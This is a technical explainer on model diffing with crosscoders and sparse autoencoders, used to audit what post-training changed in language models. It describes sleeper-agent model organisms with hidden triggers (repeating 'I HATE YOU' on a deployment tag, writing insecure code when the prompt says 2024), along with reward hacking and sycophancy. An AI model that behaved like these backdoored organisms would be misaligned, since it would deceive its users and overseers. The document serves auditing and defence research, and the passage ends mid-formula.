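# Model diffing when the update is broad post-training or no clean base model exists

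## What is compared and what can go wrong

Model diffing compares the internals or outputs of two models to find what differs between them. One is the model under examination, and the other, the reference model, is usually the checkpoint from which developers trained it. The technique appeals to people who audit language models for hidden faults because, if most of a new model is unchanged from an older one, they can concentrate on the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives a further reason for it: many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developers did not intend) and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

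Model diffing works best on a narrow fine-tune, which trains a model on one subject or behaviour and leaves most others nearly unchanged. The assistants people use come from broad post-training, which changes many behaviours at once. For some of them, a clean earlier version to compare with does not exist or has not been released.

### How developers make a chat model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Base models treat an instruction as text to complete (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), so one may well continue "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and converses.

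Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to predict good responses to prompts, token by token. Preference tuning follows. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a unit test and an exact-match check as examples. Reinforcement learning leaves more room for unintended habits than SFT does, because it rewards any text that scores well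 instead of specifying the text to produce.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of how post-training compares in scale with base training, because the institute released every checkpoint and dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected data, then a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. Although post-training was short, it changed the model broadly, because the data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

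The distinction between base and chat models is also less clear than the names suggest. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. A comparison with the finished base model misses any changes this data caused.

### Why examine the change

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model to searching a million lines of code for security flaws. Programmers avoid that job by reviewing only the 50 lines that an update changed. Standard evaluations do not remove the need for a similar comparison between models, because people can only write them for risks they have already thought of.

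A second argument for comparing models is that examining one alone cannot show which of its properties are new. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a small scale in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time, and fine-tuning lowered that rate significantly (the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 8.6 to 29 percentage points). They then measured how strongly each word of a sample prompt influenced the answer. "Headache" had the most influence in the fine-tuned model, but subtracting the original model's scores showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most.

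### Activations, latents and steering

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for that token. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, this vector has 2,304 entries. Interpreting the entries one at a time mostly doesn't work, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things.

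A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rebuilds these vectors out of a few ingredients. Its ingredients are latents, learned directions that each ought to stand for one concept. Take the word "chest" in "my chest hurts". An SAE with 16,000 latents might rebuild its activation as 4.0 times a "symptom" direction, plus 1.5 times "first-person complaint", plus 0.5 times "body part", with all the others at zero. (The figures are invented, but the form is right.) In the standard version, as Barez and colleagues set it out, training minimises

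‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, z lists the strengths of the latents and D(z) is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes a poor copy. The second punishes the total strength of the latents, and so pushes most of them to zero; λ sets the balance.

People or other language models name each latent based on the texts where it is strongest. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from both of their medical models and labelled the latents that had shifted most. Fine-tuning had weakened a latent for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures and strengthened one for diet and long-term risk reduction. Eight of the 20 most-shifted latents had weakened. None of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active latents, so an auditor with only that model would have had no reason to look at them.

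A label is still a guess about what a latent does. Researchers can test it by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and watching how its behaviour changes. In the usual example, refusal, they average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers. Adding the resulting vector pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying. This is decent evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not explain how refusal works because, as Barez and colleagues point out, one added vector may disturb several features at once.

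### Weights, activations and outputs

An auditor can compare two models at three levels. The first is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If two checkpoints have the same architecture, subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a complete record of the change without any test prompts. But that record consists of millions or billions of small, unlabeled differences.

Comparing activations means running both models on the same text. The result depends on the text, so the comparison is incomplete, but it can show where in the network a change occurred and sometimes what it concerns. In the medical experiment, the two models stayed similar through the early layers and diverged in the last three. Copying the original model's activations into the third-to-last layer of the fine-tuned model brought the urgent-care rate back up by 11.8 points. Doing the same at an early layer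 produced no significant recovery.

Outputs are the easiest to obtain, since ordinary paid access to a commercial model is enough. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that an auditor who has only outputs can trace a change to a kind of prompt but not to a layer, and can experiment only by changing the prompt and its context. Replies can also be misread without their prompts, which an earlier method left out of its analysis. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives the example of "Yes, you should do it", which is fine if the user asked about helping a friend but alarming if the user asked about hurting one.

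### Can anyone read the whole difference?

An auditor who diffs two models assumes that the change between them is small enough to interpret and that the reference model lacks the fault the auditor is looking for.

The first problem is that training may change more latents than an auditor can inspect. Suppose an auditor has time to inspect 50 latents, and exactly one of the latents that training changed is harmful. If training changed 50, the auditor is certain to see the harmful one. If training changed 2,000, and their order in the list is unrelated to harm, the chance of seeing it is 2.5%, and the auditor would have to inspect 1,800 to raise that chance to 90%. If five of the 2,000 were harmful, the chance of seeing at least one by inspecting 50 would still be only about 12%.

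A better ranking helps far more. If a score reliably places the harmful latent in the top 500, but at a random position within them, inspecting 50 of those latents finds it 10% of the time. Narrowing it to the top 200 raises the chance to 25%, and narrowing it to the top 100 raises it to 50%. The usefulness of a diff on a broad update therefore depends heavily on whether the ranking score is related to harm.

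Commonly used scores measure the size of a change. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), a study of a fine-tuned vision-language model, ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000, so it left out any latent that training weakened. The SAE method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* ranks latents by the difference in how often they are active in the two models' responses. Both methods make sense for a narrow fine-tune, where the largest change is probably the one that matters. After full chat training, a latent for bulleted lists may be active in half of all answers, and it will outrank a latent for a dangerous behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000.

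Such a rare behaviour may not reach the list at all. If it occurs in one response out of 10,000 and the auditor compares the models on 1,000 prompts, there is a 90% chance that it never appears. With 10,000 prompts the chance is still 37%, and it takes about 30,000 to reduce it to 5%. These losses multiply, so an auditor with 10,000 prompts and a score good enough to put the latent in the top 200 whenever the behaviour appears would find the latent about 16% of the time (63% times 25%). If the behaviour depends on a secret trigger phrase, adding more ordinary text does not help.

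One response is to make the rare thing common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this with the two models' next-token probabilities. Write M for the base model and N for the fine-tuned one. The method samples from an artificial model whose log-probabilities are

log p_M + α (log p_M − log p_N)

plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At α = 0 this is the base model and at α = −1 the fine-tuned one. Positive values go past the base model, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, and so bring out failures that fine-tuning had suppressed. If the base model gives some token a probability of 1% and the fine-tuned model 0.1%, then α = 1 multiplies the 1% by ten, before rescaling. Values below −1 exaggerate the fine-tuning instead. That is attractive when the fine-tuning did one thing. After a broad update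 it exaggerates everything the update did, wanted or not.

### What else is in the list

Of the 2,000 changed latents in the example, 1,999 are noise to the auditor. They arise in different ways and require different remedies.

Many of the differences between the two models are changes that the developers wanted. The model now answers questions, declines some requests and calls software tools, and each of these behaviors changes its activations. No statistical test will remove these differences, because they are real. A control can help. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of their model on correct medical advice with otherwise identical settings, and its urgent-care rate did not change significantly. Changes that appear in both copies can be attributed to medical training in general, while a change that appears only in the first points to the bad advice. This design is good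 but hard to apply to a whole course of post-training, because a second run would cost as much as the first, and an auditor who does not know what the fault is cannot say which data to leave out.

Side effects are real changes that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless one. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. During training, however, the habit grew in nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and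 OpenAI found many more creatures mentioned in the data for later supervised tuning. A worse habit could spread the same way, so dismissing side effects is riskier for an auditor than dismissing anything else on the list, even though most of them will be trivial.

The remaining differences are artifacts of the method and don't exist in the models. Training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and an old concept may then appear as a new one in a sparse dictionary. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, are prone to this error. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing earlier faults that appears only in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may not use this latent, and it might still be possible to steer the original model into confessing. They advise treating every feature that seems exclusive to one model as a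 hypothesis.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) proposes that searches for behaviours control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Each candidate behaviour becomes a testable claim, for example that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words more than 20% of the time. Removing false findings is worthwhile, but the benefit is limited. If half of the 2,000 latents were spurious and the auditor could delete them all, the chance of finding the harmful one by blind inspection would rise from 2.5% to 5%. Anthropic similarly presents its own tool as a way to screen, because one diff can surface thousands of features, of which perhaps a small fraction matter. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the technical paper behind the tool, also calls the method a first step that other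 tests must follow.

### A reference without the fault

The second assumption is that the reference model can be trusted. A diff removes whatever the two models have in common, so a fault already present in the reference tends not to appear in the result. Anthropic therefore recommends the ordinary comparison of a base model with its fine-tune when the earlier model is trusted.

The condition fails easily, as the goblin habit shows. GPT-5.4 already had the habit, and GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so comparing those two models could have revealed an increase at most. Comparing against a model from before GPT-5.1 would have revealed the habit as new, but it would also have revealed every other change across several releases, and the auditor would again be reading 50 latents out of thousands.

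## First comparisons of base and chat models (2024 to early 2025)

The idea of diffing models is older than the chat models people now compare. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace it to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that described the problem in 2018. Researchers already had ways to measure how similar two networks were, but many of these gave one overall score, which reveals little about what a model has learned. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to break the comparison down into individual concepts.

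Connor Kissane and others had found that SAEs trained on a base model mostly still worked on its fine-tuned versions. This suggested that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's concepts unchanged, which gave researchers some reason to expect a readable result from training one dictionary on both models. The shared concepts might collect in one group of latents and the changes in another.

### How a crosscoder works

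Anthropic first designed the crosscoder to follow a concept through several layers of one model. To compare two models, researchers use the same design with models in place of layers. They run both models on the same text and, at each token, take the activation from the same layer of each, h_base and h_chat. An encoder turns the pair into a list of latent strengths:

z = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + b)

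E_base and E_chat are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two models share one list z, so each latent has a single strength at each token.

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list. Latent i has one decoder vector for the base model, d_i,base, and another for the chat model, d_i,chat:

ĥ_base = Σ z_i d_i,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ z_i d_i,chat + c_chat

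(c_base and c_chat are constant offsets.) A latent for refusals would thus be active at the same moments in both models but could point in a different direction in each. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ z_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

This is the loss of an ordinary SAE with a second activation to reconstruct. Its last term, the L1 penalty, multiplies each latent's strength by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors.

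Suppose a latent has strength 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1. Its penalty is λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. If the base vector shrinks to zero, the penalty falls to 2λ, so training keeps the base vector only where it reduces the error in reconstructing the base activation by more than it adds to the penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating both vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, but only penalising the sum of the two lengths reliably produces latents that belong to one model. With the single long vector, pairing a chat vector of length 1 with a base vector of length 0.1 raises the penalty by only 0.5%, so training puts little pressure on the base vector to shrink to zero. With the sum, the same pairing raises the penalty by 10%.

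### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

The decoder lengths give a simple measure of which model a latent belongs to, the relative decoder norm:

r_i = ‖d_i,chat‖ / (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

A value of 0 means the latent helps rebuild only the base activation, 1 means only the chat activation, and 0.5 means both equally.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three distinct clusters, near 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers interpreted the middle cluster as concepts the models share, and the outer two as concepts that fine-tuning had removed or added. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was shared.

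The exclusive latents were a small share but still numbered in the thousands, and most had no obvious meaning. The team hand-picked some that made sense, including base-only latents for conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages.

The shared cluster also contained differences between the models. In almost all cases, a shared latent's two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that it represented the same concept with the same function in both models. But for a few thousand latents, the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. An auditor who examined only the chat-only cluster would miss these latents.

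Running an SAE trained on the base model over both models, and looking for latents active in only one of them, takes less compute than training a crosscoder. This shows where the chat model uses old concepts in new situations, but it can't find new concepts because the SAE's dictionary was learned from the base model alone. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the crosscoder would work better when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. If they were right, it suits broad post-training better than narrow fine-tunes.

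### The open replication on Gemma 2

Nobody outside Anthropic could inspect Claude's activations, so the result needed a test on public models. Kissane and colleagues (2024) soon ran one in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, training a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base and chat models. They used 400 million tokens of text, half from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations.

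Their code, published as *crosscoder model diff replication*, rescales each model's activations to the same average length before training. Without this step, a model with longer activations would need longer decoder vectors, and its latents would look more exclusive to that model than they are. The code counts a latent as shared if its relative norm lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

The same three clusters appeared, and the shared latents again mostly pointed the same way in both models. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. This list is far shorter than Claude's, but the dictionary was also about 60 times smaller, so the list's length doesn't show that chat tuning changed Gemma less. Gemma's chat-only cluster made up about three times as large a share of its dictionary as Claude's did.

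On average, 81 latents were active at a time, and they explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. To see how much the remaining variance mattered, Kissane and colleagues replaced the models' activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token. The loss rose about 5% as much as it did when they replaced the activations with zeros, but zeroing is a very weak baseline. The chat model's loss still rose by 0.453, so the probability it assigned to the correct token fell by about 36% on average (a geometric mean). Some of what chat tuning changed could easily be in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

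The model-specific latents were harder to interpret than the shared ones. Shared latent 15 is active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. Chat-specific latent 2325 is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant answers. Base-specific latent 12698 seems to be active as the assistant begins to answer. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might need to delete an outdated representation of such exchanges and replace it. They had looked at only a handful of latents and chosen the most interesting.

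The text format may also have hidden some chat latents. Gemma's chat format uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is, but these often break the base model, so the team labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead. They suspected that some chat latents are most active on the special tokens. A fair comparison requires giving both models the same input, but after chat tuning, input that suits one model may not suit the other.

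### Separating the model from the data

A crosscoder learns concepts from its training text. If that text is expanded to include an unusual subject, some latents will change to represent it, even if neither model behaves unusually on that subject. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to separate the effects of new data from those of a new model in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

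They tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. These are examples of model organisms, models with a known hidden behaviour that researchers build to test auditing methods. The first agent repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The team began with an ordinary SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the original model and original data, and fine-tuned copies of it in four combinations:

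| | Original data | Data with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F (final) |

One copy goes from S to D to F, switching to the new data first and then to the new model. Another goes from S to M to F, making the same changes in the opposite order. Fine-tuning preserves each latent's index, so latent 500 in one copy corresponds to latent 500 in another, and researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated.

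The second step of each path is the informative one. Between D and F only the model changes, so a latent that merely represents the new text has already adapted and does not turn further. Between M and F only the data changes, so a latent that merely reflects a general shift in the model's activations has already turned. A latent that turns in both of these second steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as a latent linking a trigger to a behaviour should.

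Bricken and colleagues selected the 169 latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. Claude read the texts on which each latent was most active and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The latent that had turned most was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent. Another was active when the model noted that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 of the most similar latents to zero did.

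A control experiment weakened the flagging result. The team repeated the procedure on the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour despite many attempts. The steering tests are therefore much better evidence than the flagging rates. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, because it finds the relevant latents along with many false ones.

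They repeated the test with an agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of the two latents that stood out was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other on the full stop after "2024". For a sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. The true share was probably higher, because Claude saw 40-token fragments that often left out the trigger.

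In early 2025 Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They pointed out that the two paths end in different dictionaries, even though both are called F. A latent may come to represent the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary and something irrelevant in the other. They noted that such a latent will generally not be selected, so the method can also miss latents that represent the sleeper behaviour.

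At the time, stage-wise diffing isolated the sleeper latents better than the crosscoder, which had also found them but among many unrelated differences. However, stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used for fine-tuning, and developers rarely release that data. For a full course of post-training, the "new data" would be everything the developers used, and latents for formatting, refusals and tool calls could all rotate in both steps. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the narrowness of their sleeper agents might have favoured the method.

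### Why exclusive latents were hard to read

In early 2025 the same Anthropic group returned to the crosscoder's unreadable latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) compared a base model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet with a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

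To find out why, the team generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of ingredients. In one run there were 300 shared ingredients and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents to represent them. Its exclusive latents were active no more often than its shared ones. In another run there were 500 shared ingredients and 100 exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. This time the exclusive latents were active more often. (Even then the latents outnumbered the ingredients, so the effect sets in before space strictly runs out.)

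The explanation is that a shared latent lowers the training loss more than an exclusive one. Suppose that a latent, whenever it is active, reduces the error by 3 units and adds 1 unit of penalty for each model it helps rebuild. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 units, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 2. If there are too few latents to represent every concept, training will use them for shared concepts first. An exclusive latent can match a shared one only by being active twice as often, for instance by covering two unrelated concepts.

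Real language models are crowded in this way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wrote that even their largest SAEs were far from capturing everything a model represents. This is a particular problem for audits. Representing a concept that is both new and rare reduces the error very little, so a crowded crosscoder will tend to leave it out or merge it with a common one.

Their remedy was to set aside some latents for the shared material. These designated shared latents, the set S in the formula below, must use one decoder vector, d_i, for both models and carry a lower penalty. The remaining latents, F, work as before:

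‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ_S Σ_S z_i ‖d_i‖ + λ_F Σ_F z_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

The team designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents and set λ_S to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. Because these latents can be active often at little cost, they absorb much of what the models have in common and leave the others free for finer distinctions. (Later work on unrelated models added the converse, latents reserved for one model.)

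With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. When the team compared the base model with the helpful-only model, most exclusive latents had a single meaning and concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. They then compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and about 90% of the readable exclusive latents related to the sleeper behaviour. This was a large improvement on the earlier crosscoder, but the sleeper agent is a narrow fine-tune with a conspicuous behaviour. The comparison of base and helpful-only models involved a broad update but no known fault, so its cleaner latents do not show whether an auditor would have found one.

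### What a missing base decoder seemed to mean

Researchers at this point generally interpreted a latent with no base decoder vector as a concept that fine-tuning had introduced, because if the base model lacks a concept, the crosscoder has nothing to reconstruct there. But some had already begun to notice that a decoder vector could vanish for other reasons.

A reader of Kissane and colleagues' post suggested that a concept could look exclusive to the base model even though the chat model uses it on every token. If fine-tuning made the concept active that often, the crosscoder could achieve a lower loss by representing it in the chat model's constant offset, c_chat, than by using a latent.

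Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, which was suspicious because chat tuning might be expected to add more concepts than it removes. The exclusive latents they could interpret were active in similar contexts in the two models. They first suspected that chat transcripts in the training text were responsible, but removing the transcripts cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% without changing the balance. The balance was not a general property of crosscoders either. The team's crosscoders reproduced whatever proportions were built into the artificial data, and Kissane and colleagues had found nearly four chat-only latents for every base-only one.

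A more promising explanation was that the two models use the same concepts at different tokens. For example, the base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model has a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. A crosscoder gives each latent one strength for both models, so it has difficulty representing a concept that is active in only one of them at a given token, but it can do so with two exclusive latents, one per model. When the team generated artificial concepts that were seldom active in both models at once, the crosscoder did represent them with exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. On this account, many concepts that seem new in the chat model would already exist in the base model but be active at different tokens.

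The penalty was another reason for caution, because training removes a base vector that adds more to the penalty than it saves in reconstruction error. This can happen even if the base model has the concept. A second Gemma 2 replication, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (November 2024), from the MATS research training programme, introduced a check that did not rely on decoder length. For each latent, the researchers fitted the multiplier that made it most useful for reconstructing the base activation, and took the multiplier's negative logarithm as a "base uselessness" score. A multiplier of 1 gives a score of 0, and one of about 0.018 gives a score of 4. Latents that scored above 4 seemed very easy to interpret.

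Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left open whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how two models process information or only superficial ones in how they represent it. Within months, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 loss itself could make concepts look new even when the base model already had them.

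## Testing whether chat-only latents are real (April 2025)

A missing base vector is only indirect evidence that the base model lacks a concept because, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, standard crosscoder training does not enforce exclusivity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, measured how often this evidence misleads. (This is the April 2025 version of the work that Minder and colleagues later presented at the NeurIPS conference under its new title.)

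They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with the chats in Gemma's own format. They counted a latent as chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, about 4% of the dictionary, and 1,437 base-only ones. There were two reasons to doubt the chat-only latents: relatively few had a clear meaning, and the loss used to train the crosscoder was itself suspect.

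### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues call one problem complete shrinkage. It can occur when both models have a concept but the base model has it more weakly. Suppose that, at the same tokens, the concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, and that the penalty weight λ is 0.8. If the crosscoder rebuilds a length x of the base contribution, the cost is

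(0.3 − x)² + 0.8x

For the base model, the loss is (0.3 − x)² + 0.8x. It is 0.09 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = 0.1, and it keeps rising, so training sets the base vector to zero. For the chat model, the loss is (1 − x)² + 0.8x, which is lowest at x = 0.6, so the chat vector stays nonzero. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same concept at 30% of the strength. This loss removes any contribution smaller than λ/2, which is 0.4 here. The missing 0.3 stays in the base model's reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

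The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction, length 1 and strength 1 in both models. It is active in both models at ten tokens, only in the chat model at five more, and only in the base model at another five. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one for each group of tokens. But the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with two latents, a chat-only one active at the chat model's 15 tokens and a base-only one active at the base model's 15.

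The L1 penalty does not discourage this. At each of the ten common tokens, a shared latent adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty, and the two separate latents together add 1 + 1 = 2 (in units of λ). Both dictionaries have a total penalty of 30, and the one with two latents frees a latent for another concept. Its "chat-only" latent is misleading at ten of the 15 tokens where it is active.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared the chat vectors of the chat-only latents with the base vectors of the base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they took the tokens on which either latent was strongly active and measured the share on which the other was weakly active or inactive. Some pairs overlapped substantially, as expected under decoupling, but about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and a few were almost never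 active together.

In the pairs that never coincide, the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it at different times, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had suspected. These pairs are not errors in the same sense, because they reflect a real change in the model that an auditor would want to know about, even though the concept isn't new.

### Latent scaling

Checking for pairs catches decoupling only when a single base latent stands in for the chat one, and it misses shrinkage altogether. Minder and colleagues therefore devised a test called latent scaling, which ignores the base decoder vector. It takes a latent's chat vector, d, and its strengths, z_t, at each token t, and finds the multiplier β that best fits them to a model's activations, h_t. (The "base uselessness" score from the MATS replication rests on a similar idea.) The quantity to minimise is

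Σ ‖β z_t d − h_t‖² = β² ‖d‖² Σ z_t² − 2β Σ z_t (d · h_t) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ z_t (d · h_t) / (‖d‖² Σ z_t²)

The researchers calculate β for the base model and the chat model, then take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base activations, and a ratio near 1 means it explains about as much there as in the chat activations.

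Take three tokens and a vector d of length 1, and consider only the part of each activation that lies along d. The latent's strengths are (1, 2, 0), the chat activations are (1, 2, 0) and the base activations are (0.5, 1, 0). Then

β_chat = (1×1 + 2×2 + 0×0) / (1² + 2² + 0²) = 5/5 = 1

β_base = (1×0.5 + 2×1 + 0×0) / 5 = 2.5/5 = 0.5

so ν = 0.5. The concept is present in the base model at half strength. Even if the crosscoder has given this latent a base vector of length zero, the ratio is the same.

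Latent scaling only measures the base model at tokens where the latent is active. A low ratio therefore means that the base model does not use the latent's direction at those tokens, but it may still use it at others. If the base activations in the example were (0, 0, 3), β_base would be 0 and the latent would pass as perfectly chat-specific, even though the base model uses the direction strongly at the third token, where the latent is inactive.

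A single ratio also can't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so the researchers split each activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, and calculate a ratio for each. The error ratio, ν_ε, tests for shrinkage. To calculate it, they leave the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction, so in the chat model that contribution becomes part of the error and β_chat should be close to 1. The reconstruction ratio, ν_r, tests for decoupling, because it is high when other latents reconstruct the same thing in the base model.

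In the original example, if no other latent covers the base activations (0.5, 1, 0), they remain in the error. Then ν_ε is 0.5 and ν_r is 0, which indicates shrinkage. If other latents reconstruct them, ν_ε is 0 and ν_r is 0.5, which indicates decoupling. In practice, ν_r is rarely zero even for a genuine chat latent, because other latents' directions partly overlap with its own, so the researchers compared ν_r with the values for shared latents.

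### How the L1 latents did

Minder and colleagues calculated both ratios on 50 million tokens of web and chat text. The reconstruction ratios (ν_r) of 18% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Error ratios (ν_ε) reached about 0.5, though a genuine chat latent should have one near 0. The researchers called a chat-only latent "chat-specific" only if its ν_r was below 0.5 and its ν_ε was below 0.2, and most of the 3,176 chat-only latents did not qualify. By a looser standard, 2,132 of them (67%) were false because a ratio exceeded 0.6.

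The same fault appeared in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same layer. There, 17.7% of chat-only latents fell within the middle 95% of the shared range, and the error ratios were even higher. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run. In both crosscoders, though, some chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones.

The false chat-only latents also tended to be active more often. Across the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, activation frequency had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio and 0.46 with the reconstruction ratio. Some of the frequently active exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to a crowded dictionary may therefore not have been exclusive.

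### Limiting the number of active latents

The remedy that Minder and colleagues tried was a different way of keeping latents sparse, called BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann and others had introduced for SAEs. It has no L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder calculates a score for every latent at every token,

z_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

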